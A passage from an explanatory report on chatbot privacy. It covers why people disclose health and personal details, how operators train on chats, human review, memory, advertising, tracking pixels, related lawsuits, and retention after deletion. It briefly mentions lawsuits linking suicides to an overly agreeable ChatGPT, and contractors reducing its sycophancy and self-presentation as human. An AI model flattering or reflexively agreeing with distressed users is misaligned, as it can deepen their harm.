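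For most users, though, the main attraction was speed, with 65% giving quick or immediate advice as a major reason. Cost and access therefore explain why a minority use chatbots for health, and that minority probably has the most to disclose. A more direct test would be whether people without access to care also uploaded more of their medical records, but KFF did not report this. The interviews can't answer this either, because Kwesi and colleagues spoke only to people who had already decided to use a chatbot, which excluded anyone equally short of money who stayed away because of privacy.

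### Giving up on protection

Some people share because they think holding back would achieve nothing. Nine of Zhang and colleagues' 19 participants justified sharing partly by saying that social media companies, governments or schools already had their data. Five of the 21 participants in the mental health interviews were openly resigned, and one said, "I can't stop it anyway." Kwesi and colleagues connect this attitude with "privacy cynicism", a term from earlier research for discounting a risk while still being aware of it.

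Resignation can be reasonable. If a company already knows where someone lives, telling it again adds hardly any risk. But people also apply this argument to new information, where it doesn't hold. A social network may have a user's home town and birthday but not the description of her panic attacks that she typed to a chatbot last night.

Neither resigned nor indifferent people change their privacy settings, but the two groups should react differently when someone offers them protection that looks as if it would work. Zhang and colleagues came close to testing this when they told their participants about ChatGPT's opt-out from training, which 14 of the 19 had not known about. Most liked it, and many wanted to use it even though they weren't worried about anything they had shared. Indifferent people would presumably not have been interested. However, expressing interest in an interview is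 easy, and the researchers did not follow up to see who changed the setting.

People can also have reasons other than resignation for taking no precautions. Of the 21 people in the mental health interviews, 11 took none. Some trusted the company to behave well. Five wanted to share their conversations because they hoped this would help improve the technology for others in distress. An operator could not tell from its records which of the 11 had left their settings alone out of resignation, trust or generosity.

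### Mistaken ideas about the chatbot

People sometimes share secrets they want to protect because they misunderstand what happens to their words. Seven of the 21 people in the mental health interviews believed that health privacy rules such as HIPAA protected their chats. HIPAA is a US law that binds doctors and insurers, but it doesn't apply to most chatbot services. One woman remembered signing confidentiality papers with therapists and assumed she had accepted something similar when she clicked "agree" on ChatGPT. Her sharing was consistent with her concern for privacy, because she thought the law protected her. False beliefs about what deletion does can reassure people in the same way.

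Many people don't know how chatbots handle their conversations. In DuckDuckGo's survey of US adults, 53% did not know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Of six other facts about how chats are handled, 43% of respondents knew none, as did about a third of self-described active AI users.

Zhang and colleagues asked their participants to draw how ChatGPT works. Eight drew something like a search engine that looks up keywords and combines the results. Four treated it as a kind of magic. Six, all with technical backgrounds, described a trained model that produces an answer word by word. Eight participants thought OpenAI used their messages only to judge the quality of the answers. One of them did not know that the text itself might go into training, so she couldn't see how a zip code in her question could turn up in somebody else's answer.

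Ignorance does not seem to be the main cause of oversharing, since learning about a risk changed few participants' minds. The researchers explained memorisation to the 16 participants who had not raised it themselves. Four became more concerned, and three of those said they might share less in future. The others mostly said that they hadn't typed anything sensitive, that nobody could connect it to them, or that they found the risk hard to imagine.

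Two of the technically trained participants understood how the model worked and brought up memorisation without prompting. One wanted help with an unpublished paper but pasted in only a sentence or a few at a time, for fear that the model would learn the whole of it. The other shared his unpublished work willingly. Two people are too few to prove much, but they show that people who understand the system accurately can still make opposite decisions about what to share.

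People also share some secrets because they fail to see how anyone could exploit them. Kwesi and colleagues use the term "intangible vulnerability" for these disclosures, which people still recognise as deeply personal. It is easier to imagine a crime involving a stolen card number than one involving a stolen account of childhood trauma. One man who told a chatbot about his struggles with his weight was alarmed by the thought of hackers finding his credit card or his children's school, but thought they would be "disappointed" by the rest of his life. This may be why survey respondents guarded their bank details so much more closely than their health information.

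### How much a guarded conversation gives away

Ten of the 21 people in the mental health interviews did try to protect themselves, usually by leaving out details that might identify them. One woman asked the chatbot to treat her as a 65-year-old character in a book. These precautions made people feel freer to talk, so they may have led them to disclose more.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, tried to measure how much a reader could infer about a person from their mental health conversation with a chatbot. Real chats rarely come with a verified description of the person who wrote them, so the researchers simulated the conversations. They took 240 profiles from the National Health Interview Survey, a large US government survey, with equal numbers of people in low, moderate and serious distress.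 They had Claude play each person, with instructions to keep personal details private by default and deflect questions that felt too sensitive. A GPT model, which could not see the profile, played the chatbot. A separate run of the same GPT model then read each transcript and tried to guess 21 attributes, such as age, occupation and history of counselling, with up to three guesses for each.

The conversations averaged about 12 messages from the simulated user. In a typical conversation, the model had enough evidence to guess nine attributes, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. That comes to about seven of the profile's 21 attributes, or 8.5 if an attribute counts as correct when any of three guesses is right. Longer conversations revealed only slightly more, and the level of distress made almost no difference. In the worst case, the model got 15 of the 21 attributes right, including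 that the person was a married 43-year-old mother who worked in a hospital and had anxiety and depression.

Wang and colleagues also report that 239 of the 240 conversations exposed at least one of six sensitive mental health attributes, and that 45% exposed all six. Both figures sound worse than they are. The simulated users had come to talk about feeling low, so a reader would expect to learn something about their mental health. An attribute also counts as exposed if any of the model's three guesses is right, and one attribute, the level of distress, has only three possible values, so three different guesses always include the right one. When only the first guess counts, the model correctly identified how often the person felt depressed, one of the six attributes, in 32% of conversations, so it can't have got all six right in more than 32%.

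To check how realistic the synthetic conversations were, the researchers compared them with transcripts of real counselling sessions. The number of attributes was almost identical (9.03 against 9.11), but the mix was quite different. The level of depression could be inferred in 86% of the synthetic conversations but only 27% of the real ones, while a person's sex could be inferred in 25% of the synthetic conversations and 86% of the real ones. Claude described symptoms like a textbook patient, whereas real people reveal personal details in passing remarks about their lives. The study therefore probably overstates how much chats reveal about mental health and understates how much they reveal about who is speaking.

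No humans took part in the study, so it provides no evidence about human motives. It does suggest that leaving out a name and deflecting a few questions hides much less than people hope.

### How the conversation draws people out

The remaining explanation is that chatting itself makes people talk more freely. One man in Zhang and colleagues' interviews told a chatbot that he missed his brother, who had died. It asked about the brother, and he shared many memories. "He wanted to know everything," the man said of the chatbot. He had not planned to share these memories, so it makes little sense to ask how he weighed the risks beforehand.

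Experiments support part of this account. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reviews research that found people reveal more about themselves after a computer has "revealed" something about itself, though the benefits depend on whether the remark seems relevant and appropriate. In a randomised trial with 502 people, Zhan and colleagues found that an empathetic, reciprocal style led people to disclose more personal information while adding little to their sense of risk. This is stronger evidence than interviews provide, because the researchers assigned the styles at random and counted what people actually disclosed.

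Other researchers think people open up because the chatbot is *not* human. Shibuya (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, analysed a 2025 online survey of 2,400 people in Japan. In the survey, 152 people said one reason they used AI was that they needn't worry what a non-human partner thinks of them. Of these, 45% had consulted AI about something they couldn't tell others, compared with 10% of everyone else. Disclosure was also more common among people who felt that the AI's reasoning resembled their own.

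The gap is large, but the two answers mean nearly the same thing, since a person who confides secrets to a machine will naturally agree that she likes not being judged by it. This reason can also explain only part of the sharing, because about three quarters of the people who had confided something to AI did not tick it. Shibuya treats the results as associations, not proof of cause.

The two accounts are easy to combine, because a chatbot can sound warm and patient without being someone the user will have to face at work or at dinner. A woman in the mental health interviews felt safer describing traumatic experiences to ChatGPT because it wasn't a person and wouldn't judge her, and she valued being able to use it whenever she needed it. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) argues that this openness can be good for people, provided that strong limits on data use protect it. Without those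 limits, people who work for the operator may read what users wrote, which users can easily forget.

It is less clear that people confide more as they get to know a chatbot. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) applies social penetration theory to machines. According to this theory, self-disclosure broadens and deepens as trust grows over repeated encounters. If disclosure also became more frequent, most messages with personal information should fall in the second half of a user's history. In Zaman and Garimella's data, the first half contained 52.2% of them, so the rate hardly changed. The typical user had disclosed something within the first 14% of their messages. However, these counts don't measure depth, so a later message about a failing marriage counts the same as an early one about a job title.

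Convenience also matters. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants shared whole documents with Claude because uploading a file was easy. Another gave ChatGPT only parts of her CV for convenience rather than privacy. She explained that the document was long and she was too lazy to drag the cursor from top to bottom.

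## What do companies use conversations for besides answering?

Besides answering, a chatbot's operator may use a conversation to train a model, tailor later chats or choose advertisements. It may also show the conversation to a paid reviewer or send parts of it to other companies. These uses expose the conversation to different people, and a setting that stops one use may not stop the others.

### What six companies allow themselves

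The Stanford study by King and colleagues is the fullest comparison of chatbot operators' terms. It covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed links to documents about its chatbot. They then opened new accounts and collected whatever the sign-up screens, chat windows and settings linked to, for 28 documents in all.

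The researchers sorted the contents by hand into categories, such as what data a company collects and whom it shares the data with. Most categories came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, the broadest American privacy law, and a few came from European law. The researchers added others for practices that neither law names, such as training a model on chats. A second team member checked each person's work. The team avoided language models because it didn't trust their accuracy.

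The table gives their main results, apart from those on retention. "Not specified" means that the documents were silent or ambiguous.

| Practice | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers an opt-out from training | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
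| Trains on uploaded documents | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Yes | No | Not specified |
| Trains on chats that people have annotated | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Trains on data from its other products | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Personalises the chatbot | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
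| Allows accounts for ages 13 to 18 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

King and colleagues conclude that all six companies appear to train on chats by default, although the table lists only five. The sixth is Amazon, whose privacy policies did not mention AI training. The conclusion about Amazon is based on a notice in its chatbot, Nova, that the company might review and keep users' interactions and files to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models". The notice is good evidence that Amazon reserved the right to train on chats, but weaker evidence that it did so.

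The study is inconsistent in places. Its table lists an opt-out for Google, but the text describes Google as offering no clear way to opt out. The text also lists Amazon among the companies that accept 13-year-olds and may train on uploaded files. The main finding on training still holds, but someone deciding whether to upload a tax return should check the operator's current terms rather than rely on a single table entry.

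King and colleagues also assume that a company that says it "may train" on conversations does so, unless the company rules it out. This assumption is sensible for a cautious user, but it doesn't show how many conversations went into training, or which ones.

### Training

Companies can train AI models on users' messages, the chatbot's replies and sometimes files, images or voice recordings. Some also use material from outside the chatbot. Microsoft listed data from its Bing search engine, its MSN news site and people's interactions with ads. Meta listed posts, photos and captions, but not private messages.

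Microsoft was the only one of the six to name details that it removes from chats before training, including names, phone numbers and addresses. It also said it blurred faces in images. Removing these details helps, but it can still leave revealing facts in the text. King and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that he has HIV and that he got it from injecting drugs.

Anthropic used to be the exception, training on conversations with its chatbot Claude only if the user had explicitly agreed. In August 2025 it announced a switch to an opt-out, and since September 2025 users have had to refuse if they don't want their conversations used for training. The change covered both free and paid plans for individuals.

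Users who don't want their chats used for training usually have to find a switch in the settings. OpenAI and Google also offer temporary chats, which they don't use for training. King and colleagues found no clear opt-out at Meta. Even a working opt-out can have exceptions. Tao, Pan and colleagues point out in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) that Anthropic's terms allow it to train on a conversation that its safety team has flagged.

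Regulators can change how companies use conversations. Tao and colleagues report that OpenAI added clearer explanations and more control over training after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over alleged breaches of European data protection law.

Rules for teenagers vary more between companies than rules for adults. In May 2025 Google trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in, and Microsoft excluded logged-in users under 18. Anthropic banned minors but did not check ages when people signed up. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI described no separate treatment for teenagers, so King and colleagues infer that they probably trained on teenagers' chats by default. Parents could not have confirmed this from the same documents.

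### People who read chats

Improving a chatbot takes human judgement, for instance about whether a reply flatters the user or misses the point of the question. Using leaked documents and real prompts, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. The contractors could see whole conversations. Part of their work was to make ChatGPT less eager to agree with people and to stop it from presenting itself as human.

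The contractors didn't see usernames, and OpenAI said it tried to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details could get through. It uses a model called Privacy Filter for this. Constantin reported in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026) that OpenAI warns in its description of the filter that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context.

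According to Constantin, reviewers could also see a summary of the user's saved memories above the prompt, which sometimes included what the person had used ChatGPT for and where they might live. A contractor rating a dinner recipe for the woman with the blood test might therefore learn about the raised liver values she had mentioned a month earlier. Leaving personal details out of one conversation doesn't help much if the reviewer also sees a summary of the others.

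Other companies also use reviewers. Google warns people not to tell Gemini anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. King and colleagues cite a 2025 *Business Insider* investigation in which contractors for Meta said they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review too. Constantin says the review covers users who switch the setting on, and that Anthropic removes account identifiers first. "Switch on" fits poorly with the opt-out that Anthropic introduced in 2025, because if the setting is on by default, review also covers people who never changed it.

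OpenAI had disclosed human review, but in a place where few people would come across it, so it is harder to say whether it had told its users. In May 2025, King and colleagues found the practice in OpenAI's documents, together with advice not to type personal information that users wouldn't want others to view. When 404 Media, which published Cox's report, asked OpenAI where it had told users, the company did not answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. Someone who worked with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

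Turning off training should keep new chats out of reviews meant to improve the model, but staff can still read them for other reasons, such as investigating abuse.

### Personalisation

Saved memory is the secondary use people notice most easily, because the chatbot brings up something they said weeks ago. In May 2025 Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all offered personalisation that lasted beyond a single chat, and Microsoft and OpenAI had it on by default. Microsoft's Copilot kept details such as a person's name, interests and goals. Anthropic has since added memory to Claude.

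Some memory features save only what the user asks them to, while others save details automatically. A user may not know that an automatic note exists until it affects an answer. People can usually switch memory off or delete individual notes, but the training setting is separate, so turning off one does not turn off the other.

Many users want a chatbot to remember their allergies or the name of their business, so turning memory on by default is easier to defend than turning training on by default, but the company's other uses of these notes raise concerns. King and colleagues ask whether operators train on the notes or share them with their other products. These questions matter more when the company also runs a search engine, a social network or an advertising business.

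### Advertising

Early chatbot policies contained little about advertising because operators did not rely on targeted ads for income. Tao and colleagues noted that by August 2025, the operators of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service, were gradually exploring advertising.

Meta went furthest in October 2025, when it announced that from 16 December it would use people's text and voice exchanges with its AI to choose the posts and ads they saw on its other services, such as Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, someone who chatted about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads. Users could adjust their ad preferences, but Meta offered no setting to exclude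 AI chats entirely. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. It said it would match ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. Advertisers would receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but not the chats. OpenAI promised not to show ads to people it knew or predicted to be under 18, or near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. Free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day, or pay for a higher plan.

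These promises address part of what people fear. In the British survey, half of participants were quite or very concerned about advertisers buying insights from their health chats. Under both companies' stated rules, an advertiser could not buy a list of people who had asked about liver disease. But Meta described which topics it would not use to select ads, whereas OpenAI's rule covered where ads could appear. OpenAI's rule does not by itself stop an earlier conversation from influencing an ad shown beside a later, harmless one.

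Both exclusions also depend on software recognising a sensitive topic, and a request for low-sugar recipes may not look like one. Even without seeing a chat, an advertiser can learn something about the user. If a company aims an ad at people interested in debt advice and someone clicks on it, the company knows why that visitor has arrived.

### Sending data to other companies

Sometimes a chatbot has to pass information on to do what the user wants. OpenAI tells users that it may send information to outside applications or search the web for them. King and colleagues found that ChatGPT could use saved memories when it wrote queries for outside search providers. Including the user's town and diet in a query may improve a search for a nearby restaurant, but the search company then receives both details and handles them under its own terms.

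Agents, which carry out tasks for the user, extend this much further. OpenAI was rolling out agents called Dots in ChatGPT by October 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix noted in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). To book an appointment, an agent must tell the clinic who the patient is. A user can limit such disclosures by not connecting other accounts, but this makes the agent much less useful.

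Tracking code does nothing to answer the user. A tracking pixel is code that a website's owner adds to its pages, usually to measure and target advertising. The complaint in *Couture v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) describes how Meta's version works. When someone opens a page that contains the pixel, their browser sends one message to the website and another to Meta at the same moment. The message to Meta includes the browser's request to the website and any other details the pixel is set to collect. If the person is logged in to Facebook in the same browser, a cookie adds their Facebook account number, which leads to a profile and usually a real name.

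Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user from San Diego, alleges that OpenAI disclosed her queries about health and money to Meta and Google by putting Meta's pixel and Google's equivalent on ChatGPT's website. She sued in May 2026 on behalf of everyone in the United States who has typed a query on the site. Another Californian, Saje Lim, had made similar allegations the week before, in a suit that Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) describes as one of the first federal cases of its kind. Plaintiffs have brought numerous similar suits over analytics tools on other websites, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing Queries To Meta, Google*.

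Neither complaint proves that the transmissions took place. PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims* lists the data in Couture's allegations as conversation topics, email addresses and lasting identifiers. Disclosing a topic such as "liver disease" next to a real name would be serious, but much less so than disclosing the full text of a conversation. Technical records of what the pages sent could settle fairly quickly whether the transmissions happened and what they contained.

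### Better terms for businesses

Chatbot operators generally don't train on conversations from business customers. King and colleagues describe the result as a two-tiered system, in which businesses get this protection by default while consumers either have to ask for it or can't get it at all.

Paying doesn't always get a user stronger privacy terms. Mistral, a French developer, told users that it trained on free accounts but not on paid ones, according to Tao and colleagues. Anthropic's 2025 change, by contrast, applied to individuals who paid for Claude. A self-employed accountant with a personal subscription may therefore have weaker terms than a junior employee at a large firm, even if both paste in the same client's financial records.

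Part of the difference comes from the contracts. With a business account, the operator normally acts as a "data processor", which handles data on the customer's instructions, and Anthropic's consumer privacy policy does not apply when it acts in that role. A large customer can also refuse to sign, which gives it bargaining power that an individual lacks and probably wouldn't think to use.

### Measuring how unclear a policy is

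Researchers can measure some of what makes these terms hard to understand. Tao and colleagues gathered 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 developers in five countries, up to August 2025. They compared successive versions and found 3,463 changes to individual sentences. Companies rewrote their policies mostly when they launched products or came under pressure from regulators.

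The policies averaged 3,346 words, about 54% longer than the 2019 average for websites and other software. In January 2026, Project Liberty's *Your AI chatbot history is being collected and used* put OpenAI's policy at 3,000 words and Anthropic's at 5,000. Anthropic's takes about 21 minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

A company's main privacy policy often doesn't describe all of its data practices. Tao and colleagues counted 27 supplementary documents for Anthropic, 24 of them help articles. King and colleagues needed six documents to work out OpenAI's practices, and in nearly every case they found a company had described some practice in a secondary document but not in its main policy. They also note that companies usually email customers about major changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the secondary documents.

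For reading difficulty, Tao and colleagues used the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of American schooling a text requires:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

A policy with 25 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores 15.4, which corresponds to the later years of a university degree. The median score for chatbot policies rose from 14.8 in 2023 to 15.7 in 2025, compared with 13.2 for general software in 2019. The formula measures only sentence and word length, so a short but vague sentence such as "We share data with partners" would be rated easy to read.

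The measure of vagueness was the share of sentences with at least one hedge from a list, such as "might" or "sometimes". This share fell from 81% in 2023 to 75% in 2025, but the policies grew longer, so the number of hedges per policy rose from about 200 to about 300. Some edits weakened promises. Mistral first claimed to use "best practices" to filter personal data out of its training material, and later only "good practices".

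The comparison with other software is less reliable than the trend. The figures for other software date from 2019 and 2021, and policies of every kind may have become longer and harder to read since then. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they used these older figures as a historical comparison. The gap in vagueness is also small, at 75% against 72%. OpenAI supplied 22 of the 74 versions, so its style affects the results far more than the style of a company with one or two.

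A company could easily improve its scores without helping anyone by replacing "we may share your prompts" with "we share your prompts", because the user still wouldn't know with whom or why. Tao and colleagues suggest some less cynical reasons for the vagueness, including products that change every few months and laws that differ between countries. Adding the missing details would make the policy longer, and King and colleagues don't think longer disclosures are the answer. They want standard formats that people can understand.

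### Did the users agree?

OpenAI relies on these documents in its defence against Couture. MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that Couture had accepted its privacy policy. In August it argued that its terms and privacy policy had made clear that other companies might receive users' prompts, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). A consent defence can succeed whether or not the alleged transmissions took place, so OpenAI's use of it doesn't show whether they did.

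Federal judges in California have recently reached different conclusions about whether signing up for a service counts as agreeing to its terms. One ruled that the sign-up and chat screens of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, didn't give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, as Law360 reported in *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The issue was whether those terms could force the case to move to Texas, but a user who had no proper notice of one clause can make the same argument about the others. The layout of a sign-up screen may therefore matter as much as the wording of the policy. In a case about voice recordings rather than chatbots, Meta won because the plaintiff had agreed to its use of his data when he opened an account, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*.

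Users who sue also have to specify what data a company accessed, even though they can't see it. According to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*, a judge dismissed a suit that accused Google of using Gemini to track private emails, chats and video calls, partly because the plaintiffs had not been specific enough about what data Google accessed. The judge allowed them to try again. Vague terms can therefore protect a company both by giving it room to act and by making its actions hard to describe in a complaint.

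Two more proposed class actions against OpenAI concern the uses described above, and the claims in both are still unproven. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that in September 2026 two ChatGPT users alleged the company had misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at outside firms reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent. Cox's reporting supports the claim that contractors read chats, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI misled anyone. The company will presumably cite its older warnings about reviewers in its defence.

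The second suit, from October, accuses OpenAI of training its models on sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. A consent defence looks weaker here, as King and colleagues argue that children cannot legally consent to such training, even if they clicked to agree.

### The argument over defaults

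Operators argue that real conversations make models better for everyone. OpenAI calls its training setting "Improve the model for everyone", and Microsoft argues that varied conversations help Copilot serve more languages and regions. Reviewing conversations may also help make chatbots safer. Lawsuits have linked several suicides to an overly agreeable version of ChatGPT, and a company can hardly learn how its chatbot treats people in distress if nobody reads what it tells them. Advertising can pay for free access, which matters to people who use a chatbot because they can't afford a counsellor.

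King and colleagues accept that companies need data to improve their models, but object to companies taking it by default. Most people never change a default, especially one whose effects they can't see. In the British survey, few participants had opted out of training, and most did not know they could. King and colleagues also consider OpenAI's label manipulative because it makes refusing feel selfish. They want companies to ask before training on anyone's chats, and never to include children by default.

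The business terms weaken the operators' case a little. If companies can serve a bank without training on its conversations, they can do the same for an individual. But the bank's employees use a model that may have learned from consumers' chats, so this doesn't prove that the models would be as good if everyone were exempt.

Anthropic competed with the largest developers while using chats for training only if users had agreed, which suggests that an opt-in is workable. It later dropped the opt-in, presumably because it expected to gain from having more data. To show that training on chats by default is worth the loss of privacy, an operator could train one model on all its users' chats and another only on chats from people who had opted in, and publish the difference.

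## What remains after a user deletes a conversation or opts out of training?

When a user deletes a conversation, the operator commits to erasing its stored copies, with exceptions. Opting out of training leaves those copies in place but limits what the operator may do with them. Neither removes what a model has already learned from the conversation.

### How long stored copies last

The table gives the rules for individual accounts at the end of 2026. It draws on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's storage page, the Gemini notice, and Google's general deletion policy.

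| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat that the user leaves alone | No end date | No fixed end date | 18 months, unless the user picks another period |
| Time to erase a deleted chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | About two months, and up to six months in backups |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | 30 days by default | About two months |
| Copies that can outlast deletion | Chats already unlinked from the account | Flagged chats (two years), feedback (five years) | Chats that reviewers have seen (three years) |

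Most of these retention periods were the same in 2025. That year, Anthropic introduced a five-year period for users who allow training, which applies only to new chats and old chats that the user resumes (Anthropic, 2025).

In the largest change of 2026, Google announced in November that it would keep temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, for about two months instead of 72 hours. It will also keep chats from people who have turned their history off for about two months. In exchange, users can now refuse training and still keep their chat history, as McNeal (2026) explains in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*. A single switch previously controlled both.

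Google increased the storage period for Gemini chats from 72 hours to two months, roughly 20 times as long, for people who had already chosen its most private setting. It gave safety as the reason. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин* (Сизов, 2026), the company did not answer when asked whether the change would affect who looks at the conversations.

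Microsoft keeps Copilot conversations for 18 months unless the user deletes them sooner. xAI promises in its *Consumer FAQs* to erase a "Private Chat" with Grok within 30 days. Meta promises not to save conversations in its Incognito Chat, though TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) notes that the mechanism for letting outsiders verify the system has faced scrutiny.

### Copies that deletion misses

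Deleting a ChatGPT conversation may not delete everything the user shared in it. ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately, in an area called Library or Space, and OpenAI does not delete that file when the user deletes the chat. Someone who uploaded a blood test as a PDF would therefore have to delete both the chat and the file. Citing OpenAI's help pages, Rojas (2026) reports in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* that the summary ChatGPT's memory feature builds from a chat can also remain for 30 days after the chat is gone.

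When a user deletes her Gemini history, Google keeps for up to three years any copies that human reviewers have seen. Google says it had already unlinked these copies from her account. OpenAI makes a similar exception for chats it has already unlinked. Unlinking hides the user's account from reviewers, but it also prevents her from deleting the copy.

Giving feedback can also preserve a conversation. When someone clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years. Google collects the last 24 hours of the person's chats along with the feedback, even if they have switched off their history, and keeps reviewed data for up to three years. A thumbs-down on a recipe can therefore preserve a conversation about liver disease from the same morning.

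Safety checks can extend storage much further. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat for breaking its rules, the company may keep the text for two years and the classifiers' scores for seven. As of August 2026, Anthropic also kept everything sent to designated models for at least 30 days, including text from business customers who had arranged for it to store nothing.

Legal duties override all of these periods. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but a court order suspended these deletions for part of 2025.

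### One conversation, deleted after a week

Suppose the woman pastes her results into Claude on 1 December 2026 and deletes the chat on 8 December. Under Anthropic's rules, her training setting affects what may remain after the deletion.

| Date | Training off | Training on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | Anthropic saves the chat | Anthropic saves the chat and may add a de-identified copy to its training data |
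| 8 December 2026 | The chat disappears from her history | The chat disappears from her history, and Anthropic may not use it for future models |
| 7 January 2027 | Last day for erasing the chat from storage | Last day for erasing the chat from storage |
| December 2031 | | End of the five-year limit on de-identified training data |
| No fixed date | | Any model that had already started training on the chat keeps what it learned |

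The 2031 date is an outer limit. Anthropic promises not to train future models on a deleted chat, but it does not say whether it also erases the de-identified copy or leaves it unused. A safety flag would add a later date to each column, December 2028 for the text and December 2033 for the scores.

With training on, the main risk is that a training run picked up the chat during that one week. This probably didn't happen, because developers usually collect and prepare data well before they train on it, but she has no way to check. The risk would have been considerably higher if she had waited a year before deleting the chat.

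In ChatGPT, the ordinary copy would also be gone by 7 January under either setting, unless OpenAI had already unlinked the chat from her account. In Gemini, erasing the chat would take until about early February 2027, and backups would last until around June. If a reviewer had seen the chat, the reviewed copy could remain until December 2029.

If she had instead kept the chat and only switched training off on 8 December, Anthropic would have excluded both her old and new chats from future training. In its August 2026 notice, Google promised this only for future chats, so a Gemini user who wanted to exclude an old conversation also had to delete it.

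### What users think these settings do

Malki and colleagues tested whether people understood such settings. They designed screens for an unbranded chatbot, modelled on ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and showed them to the participants in their British survey. One screen had a switch for opting out of training, and participants chose which of three effects they thought it had.

Just over half (54%) correctly answered that the company would stop using their data in future but the model would keep the patterns it had already learned. Another 36% thought opting out would also remove those patterns. The remaining 10% expected the company to continue training on their data anyway, which suggests distrust as much as confusion.

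People misunderstood deletion more. When asked about pressing "Delete all chats", 76.4% said their chat history would be permanently erased immediately and 11.8% said within days, but OpenAI allows itself 30 days. As for the patterns learned from their chats, 31.8% said these would leave the model immediately, 11.4% said within days, and 47.4% correctly said never. Answers about deleting the whole account were almost the same.

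When one of the survey's scenarios said that information could remain in a model after deletion, nearly all of the same participants accepted this, but more than four in ten did not apply the idea when looking at a delete button. This suggests that a warning next to the button would help more than a general explanation elsewhere.

"Never" is also a slightly harsh standard. Operators replace their models every few months, and a new model trained without the deleted chat contains nothing from it, unless the operator trained it on the old model's output. Only 2.4% chose "within years", which may be the most realistic answer for a user whose operator retires its old models.

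Malki and colleagues found that no popular chatbot adequately explained memorisation in its interface, privacy policy or help pages. Anthropic now tells users on its storage page that their data stays in models it has already trained, but the page does not explain what that means, which depends on what a model retains.

### How a model stores a passage

A language model learns by predicting text. The training software gives it the start of a passage, compares its prediction with the real next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the model's parameters to make the real token slightly more likely. The software repeats this across trillions of tokens.

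Most of what a model learns this way is not specific to any one person. After training on thousands of discussions of liver tests, for example, it will associate certain raised values with heavy drinking. Removing one woman's chat would make almost no difference to that association, and she has little reason to mind it. But if the model memorised her chat, it would produce her own test results when given her name or the opening of her message. The survey's phrase "patterns that the model has learned from my data" covers both kinds of learning, although only memorisation threatens her privacy.

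Repetition makes memorisation much more likely. Training on a sentence once changes the model's parameters slightly, and training on other text soon changes them in other directions. Each repetition of the sentence changes them in the original direction again. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

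Models memorise repeated text best. A chat about a blood test is normally unique, so it is less likely to be memorised than a CV or a summary of medical history that someone pastes into thirty conversations. Malki and colleagues also cite research that found a higher risk of leakage for text with special characters, such as the @ in an email address.

### How researchers measure memorisation

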